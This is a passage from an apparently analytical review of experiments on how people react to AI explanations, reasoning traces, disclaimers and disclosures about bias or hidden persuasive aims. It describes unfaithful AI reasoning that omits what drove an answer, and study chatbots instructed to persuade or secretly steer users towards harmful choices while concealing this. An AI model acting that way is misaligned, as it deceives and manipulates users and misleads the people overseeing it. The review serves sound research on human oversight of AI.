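If a warning had made Kim and colleagues' participants ignore the explanation completely, they would have behaved as they did when they saw only the answer. They would have accepted 78.2% of wrong answers instead of 82.8%, and 67.2% of right answers instead of 78.2%.

In most settings, people would do worse by ignoring the reasons. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at these rates, they would make about 72 correct decisions in 100 with the reasons and 63 without them. Ignoring the reasons would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 21 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Ignoring Palod and colleagues' traces looks even worse, because people would have accepted fewer right answers and no fewer wrong ones.

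A useful warning would therefore have to do something other than cancel the explanation's effect, such as prompting people to check the answer itself or helping them see which explanations to distrust. In an experiment, a warning that lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points might look weak, but under Kim and colleagues' conditions it would have removed the whole increase caused by the reasons.

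### Do people assume that explanations are faithful?

Many people also seem to believe that an AI's explanation reports how it reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its responses as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step layout of a maths solution convinced some of them, and others pointed to the presence of sources.

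Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea. One said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common either view is, but a warning would presumably give the nine information that the three already had.

### Can readers tell which step mattered?

Levy and colleagues' results suggest that people who assume a trace is faithful would not notice, on reading it, that some steps had no influence. When asked which sentence in a trace had influenced a target sentence, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did this poorly even though each question showed how the target sentence would have changed without the influential one, and the researchers paid bonuses for high scores. The best of the 80 participants got 48% of the 50 questions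 right. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or familiarity with reasoning traces. Pooling everyone's votes raised the score to only 40%. Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, which is below the level of guessing, on those from Qwen3-32B.

One question shows why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence in the trace was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," and deleting it changed the text that followed. Most readers would look instead for the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but the problem also gives that number, so the model could presumably still find it after the researchers deleted the restatement.

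A person can thus understand the arithmetic perfectly and still fail, because the test measures how well they predict how the model's text would continue. The result suggests that an overseer shouldn't point to a line in a trace and call it the reason, but it doesn't show that people can't see which facts support a conclusion.

The reasoning may sometimes contain no decisive line. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. After a cue such as "An expert thinks the answer is B", most of the reasoning contained no step that changed this chance substantially, because the cue had already largely settled the answer. A radiologist searching six lines of reasoning for the decisive observation could therefore pick the most impressive one when the referral note had largely determined the answer.

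### Can readers spot false reasons and missing steps?

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine being a news reporter who gets headline suggestions from an AI assistant. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 11 styles, and in two of these the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation of its reasons.

When people rated the responses one at a time, they trusted all the styles about equally. When they ranked responses side by side, they put the deliberately false explanations lower. Overseers usually see one output at a time, so the equal ratings probably reflect their situation better. The experiment measured only how much people said they trusted the responses, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked whether the ordinary explanations were faithful. Those explanations may also have been unfaithful,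 though unintentionally.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one image with a short scenario, the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers either left the reasoning intact, removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

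| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

The missing step is the error most like an explanation that leaves out what produced the answer. About 60% of people missed it, even though the researchers had just asked them to look for an error. An overseer in a busy department who hadn't been asked to look might do worse. Park and colleagues also had a model examine ordinary outputs from six AI systems, and it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations, depending on the system. Some of those omissions may be harmless, because people and models both leave out steps that seem too obvious to state. A careful reader can in principle reconstruct a missing logical step, but can't tell from the explanation that the model would have changed its answer if the referral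 note had been different.

People who agreed with the AI's verdict reported fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29). Park and colleagues say their findings do not show that agreement makes people stop looking for errors. Participants answered the question about errors before they rated their agreement, so finding an error may have lowered their agreement. Those who missed a planted error rated their agreement at 4.08 out of 7, almost the same as people who had read reasoning with no planted error (4.21), while those who found the error gave 3.30.

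Park and colleagues also varied the tone at random, which makes it easier to tell whether tone affected people's judgments. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used cautious words such as "might", 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it used many words such as "definitely". The researchers interpret this as a fall in people's ability to detect errors. But the three figures seem to include the reasoning without errors, where reporting an error is a false alarm. They average about 46%, which is close to the average of about 48% across all four kinds of reasoning in the table and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or not.

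### An experiment where bogus reasons didn't persuade

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023) found a different result. The researchers played 80 people clips of ten old Eurovision entries and asked whether each song had finished first or last. Participants then saw predictions supposedly from an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers. The researchers had actually generated the predictions themselves, so that half were wrong and often contradicted the participant. Half the participants also read an explanation of each prediction. For each explanation, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT write a plausible paragraph about why that line had decided the outcome.

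Seven of the 40 people who read the bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only its predictions. That difference is well within chance, and both groups switched on average in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. People relied on the AI so little without explanations that bogus ones could hardly have reduced their reliance. Participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which Spillner and colleagues suggest may have made them reluctant to change it. The experiment gives reason to doubt that just any plausible explanation will sway people, but it is weak evidence that bogus explanations make them rely on the AI less.

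False reasoning can persuade people under other conditions. *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (MIT Media Lab, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive AI explanations strengthened people's belief in false information. Those explanations argued for claims about the world, and their effect may differ from that of a false account of how the AI reached its answer.

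Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study had enough information to notice that some of the AI's explanations couldn't be its real reasons. The researchers had told them that the AI had only the artist, the country and the lyrics, yet some explanations mentioned the singer's emotive delivery or the song's upbeat tempo. In written comments, several participants said the AI had too little information to predict well, and one noticed that the explanations contradicted one another, but nobody pointed out that the AI couldn't have heard the songs.

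## Do general warnings that an AI may be wrong change decisions?

A general warning is a notice that an AI system can be wrong, without details about where or how it fails. A company can put the same warning under every answer at almost no cost. In most experiments so far, these warnings had little or no detectable effect on people's decisions, and only a few results suggest that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

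### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard ChatGPT warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, each deliberately written with signs of two diagnoses, and chose between the two. The student then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT, which always favoured the other diagnosis and gave reasons for it. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning with the feedback, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." All the students could then change their diagnosis.

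Students switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean no difference. Starting from 15.3%, that interval corresponds to switching rates from roughly 8% to 32%, so the warning could have about halved switching or doubled it.

The interval's width also shows roughly how large an effect the trial could have missed. It implies a standard error of about 0.44 for the logarithm of the odds ratio. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is an odds ratio of about 0.29. To have that chance of being detected, the warning would have had to cut switching from 15% to about 5%. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, reasons increased agreement with wrong answers by nearly 5 points. This trial would probably have missed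 the effect of a warning that cancelled that whole increase.

Neither diagnosis was clearly right, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the trial can't show whether the warning improved the students' judgment. All the students read an explanation along with ChatGPT's opinion, so even if the warning had reduced switching, it would have been unclear whether they had discounted the explanation or just the opinion.

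Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a warning could hardly lower it. They cite a weight of advice of 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. But with only two options, each weight is always 0 or 1, so the average of 0.15 is the switching rate again. If the earlier studies mostly used numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way towards the advice, the comparison is loose. Familiarity could also explain the result, because the students without the warning had probably seen the same warning many times while using ChatGPT.

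Still, 15% is low. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The consent form had disclosed that the study involved some deception, yet participants came round to a consistently wrong assistant's position 48% of the time when nobody showed them the right answers afterwards. The figure fell to 21% when they saw the right answer after each conversation. A warning has more room to reduce reliance among people like these participants than among the medical students.

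### A disclaimer that helped on one task

Reliance was also high in an experiment by Bo and colleagues. People answered two five-option logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars, each time before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. All the advice came with an explanation, and on the logic questions it was right half the time.

One group saw a disclaimer after the advice. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The reason given was that the model might lack information about the person's context. Another group saw the advice with its uncertain words highlighted. A third group saw the advice with the direct answer removed, so they had to work out which answer the advice supported.

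The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the answer. For the jars, people count as having taken the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it. The last two columns, for discrimination (d′) and general reluctance (c), are calculated from the percentages.

| Task and advice | Helpful advice taken | Unhelpful advice taken | d′ | c |
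|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Logic, with disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Logic, uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Logic, no direct answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Jars, plain | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, with disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer took less of the unhelpful advice and slightly more of the helpful advice. Their overall willingness to take advice hardly changed, so they seem to have become better at judging it. Their confidence also matched their choices better, rising less when they were wrong to follow the AI than when they were right to. No other group showed this difference.

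With the jars, the disclaimer made people take less advice, both helpful and unhelpful, and d′ did not change. The d′ result depends somewhat on the cut-off for counting advice as taken. If any movement towards the advice counts, d′ rises from 0.30 to 0.57, and if only near-total adoption counts, it rises from 0.39 to 0.53. The disclaimer did not significantly improve Bo and colleagues' own measure, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice taken, at any of the three cut-offs.

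They suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction on the logic questions to interrupt a habit of going along with the AI. The advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, and they think some people may have used it as a shortcut while others ignored it. Another possible reason is that people can check an argument by rereading the passage but can't check a bean estimate by counting, because some of the beans are hidden. This explanation would fit better if the disclaimer had made people spend much longer on the advice, but it added the least time of the three changes.

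The logic result may also be due to chance. The improvement in the ratio had a p-value of 0.04 and was the only significant improvement among twelve comparisons of that ratio, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The 5-point rise in helpful advice taken was not significant and comes to about three decisions. Final accuracy on the logic questions didn't differ significantly between the groups either. However, Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study that is consistent with the logic result, in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect AI guidance.

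*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) also found that a warning seemed to improve people's judgment. Participants rated the truthfulness of genuine content and of content with minor or major AI fabrications, with or without a warning that it might be inaccurate. Warned participants detected more of the fabrications, and their ratings of the genuine content did not fall significantly. However, the rating task already had participants looking for errors, which people using an AI to get something done may not be doing.

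### Doubt about the reasoning itself

None of these warnings mentioned the AI's reasoning. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Seeing the Reasoning* by adding a sentence of doubt to the reasoning. They gave 68 people six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, with an AI's answer and step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning ended with a statement of confidence, a statement of doubt (such as "I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question") or neither. Each person saw each kind of ending twice, once after sound reasoning and once after reasoning with a planted flaw.

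People accepted 91% of the answers when the reasoning ended with neither doubt nor confidence, 84% when it ended in doubt and 96% when it ended in confidence. Each figure is based on 136 decisions, so the drop from 91% to 84% is about ten acceptances. Sun and colleagues report that the endings significantly affected people's decisions overall, but they give no separate test of that drop in the text. If all the decisions were independent, the drop would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Comparing each person's decisions across the three versions could make the test more sensitive. But people who saw all three versions may have noticed the wording more than they would in ordinary use.

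It is also unclear whether accepting fewer answers was an improvement. In the Miami example, the flawed reasoning placed the city in California and then concluded, correctly, that it isn't on the West Coast. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that reasoning rejected a correct answer. Planted flaws lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%, about as much as the doubt did. An overseer would need the doubt to lower acceptance more when the reasoning is flawed than when it is sound, and the published averages don't show whether it did.

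Of the experiments on general warnings, this one comes closest to testing a warning about unfaithful explanations, but Sun and colleagues use "unfaithful" for reasoning that is incorrect or inconsistent with the answer. A reader can sometimes find such errors by checking the steps. "I'm somewhat hesitant" is a reason to check them, but checking wouldn't reveal an influence that the steps leave out, such as the radiologist's referral note.

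The doubt was also in the AI's own voice and attached to one answer, so people could reasonably take it as information about that answer. In an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" lowered their confidence in the system and their tendency to agree with it, which fits Steyvers and colleagues' results. A fixed line under every answer doesn't show which answers are doubtful, and this may be why its effects are weaker. None of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of warning.

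### Between reading a warning and acting on it

Blanchard and colleagues used their distinction between scepticism, checking and reliance to classify 18 studies. Nearly all measured reliance, six examined checking and only two examined scepticism. When a warning fails to change reliance, it is therefore usually impossible to tell whether people missed it, disbelieved it, didn't bother to check, or checked and found nothing wrong.

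Among medical students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who were warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who weren't warned. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059), but the warning may have made some students engage more critically with advice they were going to reject anyway, an effect that their final diagnoses alone would not show.

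In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues measured the steps separately. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of an AI's answers to two everyday questions. Half the participants also saw a note that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, with advice to check authoritative sources and consult professionals. Labels below the answer, such as "authoritative source A", didn't point to any actual source.

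| | Answer alone | With note and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the AI (out of 7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Intention to check (out of 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Opened a panel of source information | 27% | 42% |
| Intention to rely on the answer (out of 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |

Trust fell slightly and the intention to check rose, but the intention to rely on the answer barely changed. The intention to check may have risen partly because the questions asked whether people would cross-check, prefer authoritative sources and consult professionals, which is almost exactly what the note had recommended. Opening the panel was an action rather than an intention, but the difference could be chance, and reading a short panel isn't the same as verifying an answer. Yu and colleagues also report better "trust calibration", but their index is the intention to rely minus the intention to check. They didn't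 compare right answers with wrong ones, so the index can't show that people relied on the AI more appropriately.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people whether they would seek a second opinion after reading medical advice from a chatbot. Between 50% and 89% said they would for each of the seven pieces of advice with a disclaimer, compared with about 41% to 88% for each of the eight without one. This is weak evidence about the effect of disclaimers, because the advice also differed in accuracy, tone and medical condition. The 89% figure was for advice claiming that heartburn is never dangerous, and that claim probably alarmed people more than the disclaimer did.

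Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment they cite, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of a particular piece of AI-written misinformation. Their conclusion seems right, but they overstate their case by calling Bo and colleagues' experiment the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. Their own table classifies that experiment as measuring only reliance, and the disclaimer appeared to change reliance.

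An organisation that posts a disclaimer about its AI system often also advertises the system as reliable or already vetted, which can undercut the warning. A radiologist whose hospital has announced that its AI passed a rigorous review may give little weight to small print saying that it can make mistakes.

### Do warnings make people reject sound output?

A general warning that makes people more careful may also make them suspicious of everything. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Another watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and a picture, and judged whether each event had happened.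 Four of the items were genuine and four were AI-made fakes.

People who had watched the disinformation video were more likely than the control group to call an item fake, with an odds ratio of 1.16. If people would otherwise call about half the items fake, that is a rise of about 4 percentage points. The increase was similar for genuine and fake items. Both groups were poor at telling them apart, with a d′ of 0.14 after the video and 0.12 in the control group. Some participants wrote that they no longer knew what to believe.

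The evidence for this extra suspicion is weaker than it first appears. The significant result (p = 0.019) comes from an analysis that seems to treat each person's eight answers as independent, which tends to make chance differences look more convincing. When Tulin and colleagues gave each person one score for their tendency to answer "fake", the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.117). The video was also about people using AI to deceive the public, which may cause broader distrust than a note that an assistant sometimes makes mistakes. Like a general warning, though, it gave viewers no way of telling good items from bad.

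Even a small increase in suspicion can do harm when most output is right. Suppose a warning makes radiologists 4 percentage points less likely to accept any draft, right or wrong, in a department where 97% of drafts are correct. In every 1,000 drafts, they would reject about 39 more correct ones and about one more wrong one. The department might accept this trade-off to catch a missed bleed if radiologists only recheck the scan when they reject a draft. But the warning does more harm than good if they overrule the correct reports.

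Warnings don't always reduce trust in accurate content. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants rated genuine content about the same with or without a warning. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants took helpful advice on the logic questions slightly more often after a disclaimer. On the jar questions, they took it less often, 74% of the time with the disclaimer compared with 80% without. That difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real decrease.

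### Can a disclaimer make an AI seem honest?

A disclaimer might make an AI seem more trustworthy, just as a person can seem more trustworthy for admitting to being fallible. The evidence for this comes largely from study participants' comments. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine and AI, some of which included a disclaimer. In written answers, some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which gave them more confidence in the information.

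The ratings don't show that disclaimers raise trust. Todkar compares trust between subjects and between writing styles, but reports no comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and these ratings did not differ significantly between small print, bold print and a banner at the top. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.23 to 3.40 from those who saw one, so these ratings are weak evidence of its effect. The study was exploratory, and it recorded what people said about their trust but no decisions that could be right or wrong.

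On average, randomised comparisons suggest the opposite. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, doubt about the reasoning lowered trust in the answer from 3.97 to 3.75 out of 5, even though some participants said they valued explicit statements of uncertainty. Trust also fell slightly among the older adults in Yu and colleagues' study when they saw the note and source labels. Some people may read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty while more people become more cautious, in which case the average would hide the first group. According to Blanchard and colleagues, no study has examined whether users see disclaimers as credible or manipulative.

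### When the same warning appears every time

Almost all these results come from people's first few encounters with a warning. The medical students saw three cases, and half of Bo and colleagues' participants finished their four questions in under ten minutes, but a radiologist might see the same warning under thousands of drafts. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings for chatbot users, cites computer security research in which people became less attentive to repeated warnings and followed them less often. It recommends fewer redundant warnings, but says only longer trials in everyday use can show whether this keeps people's attention.

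Bo and colleagues expect regular users to get used to their disclaimer, so they think it may work best for new or occasional users. They suggest showing such a warning only when errors are especially likely. Todkar's evidence doesn't support the claim to have found "banner blindness", meaning that people overlook a notice because they are used to seeing it there. The influence of a banner above the AI paragraphs was rated 3.11, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer, a gap of only 0.01 on an unreliable question.

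Outside the laboratory, lawyers have had repeated warnings about fabricated citations, including from courts that fined other lawyers. A public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite still listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI fabrications by May 2026. Warnings haven't eliminated the problem, but nobody has counted the fabrications that lawyers caught because of a warning.

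## Do people discount an explanation once they are told what is wrong with it?

A specific warning about what is wrong with an explanation or where the AI fails gives people more to act on than "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The most direct warning about an unfaithful explanation would be that the reasoning shown isn't what produced the answer. As of 5 December 2026, no known experiment has given people that warning and measured what they then accepted or rejected. In the closest experiments, researchers told people that an AI lacked a decisive fact, discriminated against women, or was trying to steer them. People usually adjusted to what they had learned, but some of the AI's influence remained, and it is hard to say how much of that influence was justified.

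### The missing experiment

Two studies came close to answering this question. In the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the explanations had no connection to the supposed AI's predictions, but the researchers didn't tell participants this before they decided. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied how accurate a classifier was and how truthfully the explanations represented the classifier. Accuracy affected people's trust more than the explanations did, and nonsensical explanations could lower trust. Because both studies tested how people react to poor explanations unaided, they didn't compare people who knew about the problem with people who didn't.

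To test the warning itself, researchers would need answers whose causes they know. They could get these from the hint test by keeping only the cases where a planted hint changed the model's answer and the explanation didn't mention the hint. Some hints would point to the right answer and others to a wrong one, so participants would judge both correct and incorrect answers. Half the participants would see only the answers, and half would also see the explanations. A random group within each half would read a warning such as "This AI's written reasons do not report how it reached its answers."

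The results would be ambiguous without a group that is warned about the explanations but can't see them. The invented figures below are the shares of wrong answers that people accept.

| | Answer alone | Answer and explanation | Extra acceptance with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Warning, and people discount the explanation | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Warning, and people only grow suspicious of the AI | 35% | 50% | 15 points |

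In both rows with a warning, people who see explanations accept 50% of the wrong answers, down from 65%. In the first, the explanation no longer sways them, while in the second they doubt the AI in general but the explanation sways them as much as before. Researchers couldn't distinguish these two cases if they showed everyone an explanation. They would also need the same figures for right answers.

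The experiment would also have to be fairly large. A warning that cancelled the whole effect of the reasons in Kim and colleagues' study would lower acceptance of wrong answers by only about 5 percentage points. With acceptance near 80% and n judgments of wrong answers in each of the four groups, the standard error of the difference between two differences is √(4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n), or 0.8/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which requires roughly 2,000 judgments per group. If each person judged ten wrong answers, the experiment would need 800 people in total, or somewhat more because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. This is feasible, since two of the experiments described below recruited well over a thousand people online.

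### People who know that the AI lacks a decisive fact

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For each candidate, they first decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision.

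For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others in the formula that set the right answers. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, a second also read a paragraph of reasoning, and a third read a longer version with three lines of argument.

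| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Fall in agreement (points) | 11.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Rise in accuracy (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in all three groups took the notice and the new rating into account. But those who read reasoning reduced their agreement by 8.7 or 9.0 points, compared with 11.5 for those who didn't, so reading it made the adjustment a little under a quarter smaller. The longer version had no more effect than the short one. This happened even though every participant had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

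Extensive reasoning cut people's disagreement with the AI by about 18% before the notice and 19% after it, even though they then knew that the AI was missing the most important rating. Brief reasoning cut disagreement by about 12% before the notice and 18% after it. The gap in disagreement between people with and without reasoning grew from between 1 and 2 percentage points to about 4. This may simply be because there was more disagreement to reduce, as people without reasoning disagreed with the AI about 11.3% of the first 20 candidates and 22.7% of the next 20. The wider gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the notice backfired.

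The effect of the notice alone is unknown, because nobody judged the last 20 candidates without it. Participants also received the personality rating at the same time, along with fresh training on the ten past cases. Most of the fall in agreement may have come from their use of a better source of information rather than from the notice.

It is also uncertain how much the reasoning harmed people's decisions. Chen and colleagues conclude that it made people use less of their own knowledge that the AI lacked, because accuracy rose less in the groups with reasoning. But reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, which left them less room to improve. People who had read the AI's reasoning 20 times may also have learned to interpret the past cases as it did. They would then have agreed with the AI more often even when deciding alone, and the published agreement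 rates would include this agreement because they count final decisions.

Participants read a model's rewrite of Gemini's reasoning, although the paper presents AI reasoning as naturally containing signs of uncertainty and not being written to persuade. For the extensive version, the researchers asked the model for three alternative reasons supporting the final decision, phrased as if the AI were still figuring things out. For the brief version, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". The results therefore apply better to polished after-the-fact explanations than to raw traces. They are also more relevant to unfaithful explanations than the paper suggests, because participants read a settled decision presented as deliberation, and the notice didn't mention this.

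The notice described a gap in the AI's information. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would have had the same gap, because the AI couldn't have used a rating it never received. Participants could also fill the gap by consulting the rating themselves. A radiologist who learns that the six lines of reasoning may omit a real influence on the draft has no such rating to consult, and might find it harder to adjust.

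### People who know that the AI is biased

A warning can also describe a systematic fault in the AI's answers. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead and used a model that was biased against applicants from women's colleges. The analysis covered 350 people, about three-fifths of whom also saw a bar chart explaining each prediction by showing how much each listed feature contributed.

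The bars were accurate because the researchers calculated them from the model's own weights. But they were incomplete, since participants saw only five of the 14 ordinary features the model used.

Every participant judged ten applicants, read a disclosure and then judged ten more. According to the disclosure, the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate at which it accepted men, when the figure should be at least 80%. About half of those who saw universities also learned which colleges were associated with women. The rest learned only that models can discriminate through indirect clues, for example by using postcodes as a clue to race.

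Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by dividing each participant's acceptance rate for women by their rate for men, so that 1 means equal rates. Before the disclosure, explanations lowered this ratio in both groups. People whose explanation included a bar for gender were more likely to call the model unfair, yet they accepted fewer women than people who saw no explanation.

The next table shows what happened to the ratio after the disclosure. The last column, which isn't in the paper, adds the first and third columns and subtracts the second to give the effect of explanations among people who had read the disclosure.

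| Feature shown, and what the disclosure covered | Effect of explanations before disclosure | Change after disclosure, without explanations | Change after disclosure, with explanations | Effect of explanations after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: the bias | −0.13 | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.13 |
| University: the bias | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| University: the bias and the list of colleges | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.16 | 0.00 |

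This is close to the comparison that the missing experiment would make. The explanations lowered the ratio by as much after the disclosure as before it for people who saw gender, but the effect disappeared for people who saw universities and learned which were women's colleges. The gender group could already see the bias in the bar chart, so they learned little from the disclosure, whereas people who saw only "Bryn Mawr College" may not have known that the model was penalising women. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to recognise discrimination from the charts.

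The groups had only 45 to 69 people, and chance could easily move the figures in the last column by 0.1 in either direction. Everyone read the disclosure before judging the second ten applicants, so some of the changes could have come from practice or from the survey after the first ten, which asked whether the AI was fair to different genders.

Even where disclosure worked best, it mostly undid harm the explanations had done. People given both explanations and the full disclosure did not make significantly fairer decisions than people given neither. Goyal and colleagues therefore don't recommend the combination when the main aim is fairer decisions, though they think disclosure is worth adding if people will see explanations anyway.

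People who corrected for the bias could expect to lose some accuracy, because the researchers had assigned genders so that women in their data really were less likely to repay. Among people who saw universities and explanations, accuracy fell by one or two points after the disclosure. The experiment can therefore show whether people resisted a known bias, but not whether they became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

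Participants' comments suggest how discounting can fail. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Another, who had been warned and knew about the bias, still kept a prediction that a woman would repay late. The participant's reason was that she seemed to have more negatives than positives, but her positives would have outweighed her negatives if the participant had ignored the chart's bar for gender.

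Unfaithful explanations are harder to correct because they omit the feature that caused the bias. A hospital might tell its radiologists that the drafts lean towards "no acute haemorrhage", which is like disclosing the bias without the list of colleges. If it adds that this happens when the referral note says "routine follow-up", the radiologists know which drafts to recheck. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the second notice is more likely to help, although the difference between their two university groups is too small to establish this.

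### People who know what the AI is trying to do

An AI's advice can also have a hidden purpose. The reasons the AI gives may then all be true but not explain why it gave the advice. Researchers have begun to test what happens when people learn the purpose.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. A control group saw no notice. A second group saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group saw the same label with the words "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, and an excerpt from its instructions, including the order to conceal its aim. The third group had to stay on that page for at least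 ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout their chat.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The label probably had no effect because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been. People who knew the chatbot's purpose reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments.

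So the disclosure halved the chatbot's influence, a much larger effect than most general warnings have. It is unclear whether it should have removed more. A sound argument for a policy deserves some weight even from a chatbot with an agenda, and policy questions have no agreed answers that would show how much. Some people may also have understated how far their opinion had moved, because they had just read that somebody wanted to move it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

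In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) went further and attached disclosures to individual replies. They had 488 people in the US ask a chatbot for advice while it secretly steered them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants saw no disclosures. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that it could be manipulative, and from then on a small tag marked each manipulative reply. If they clicked on a reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden incentive it might serve.

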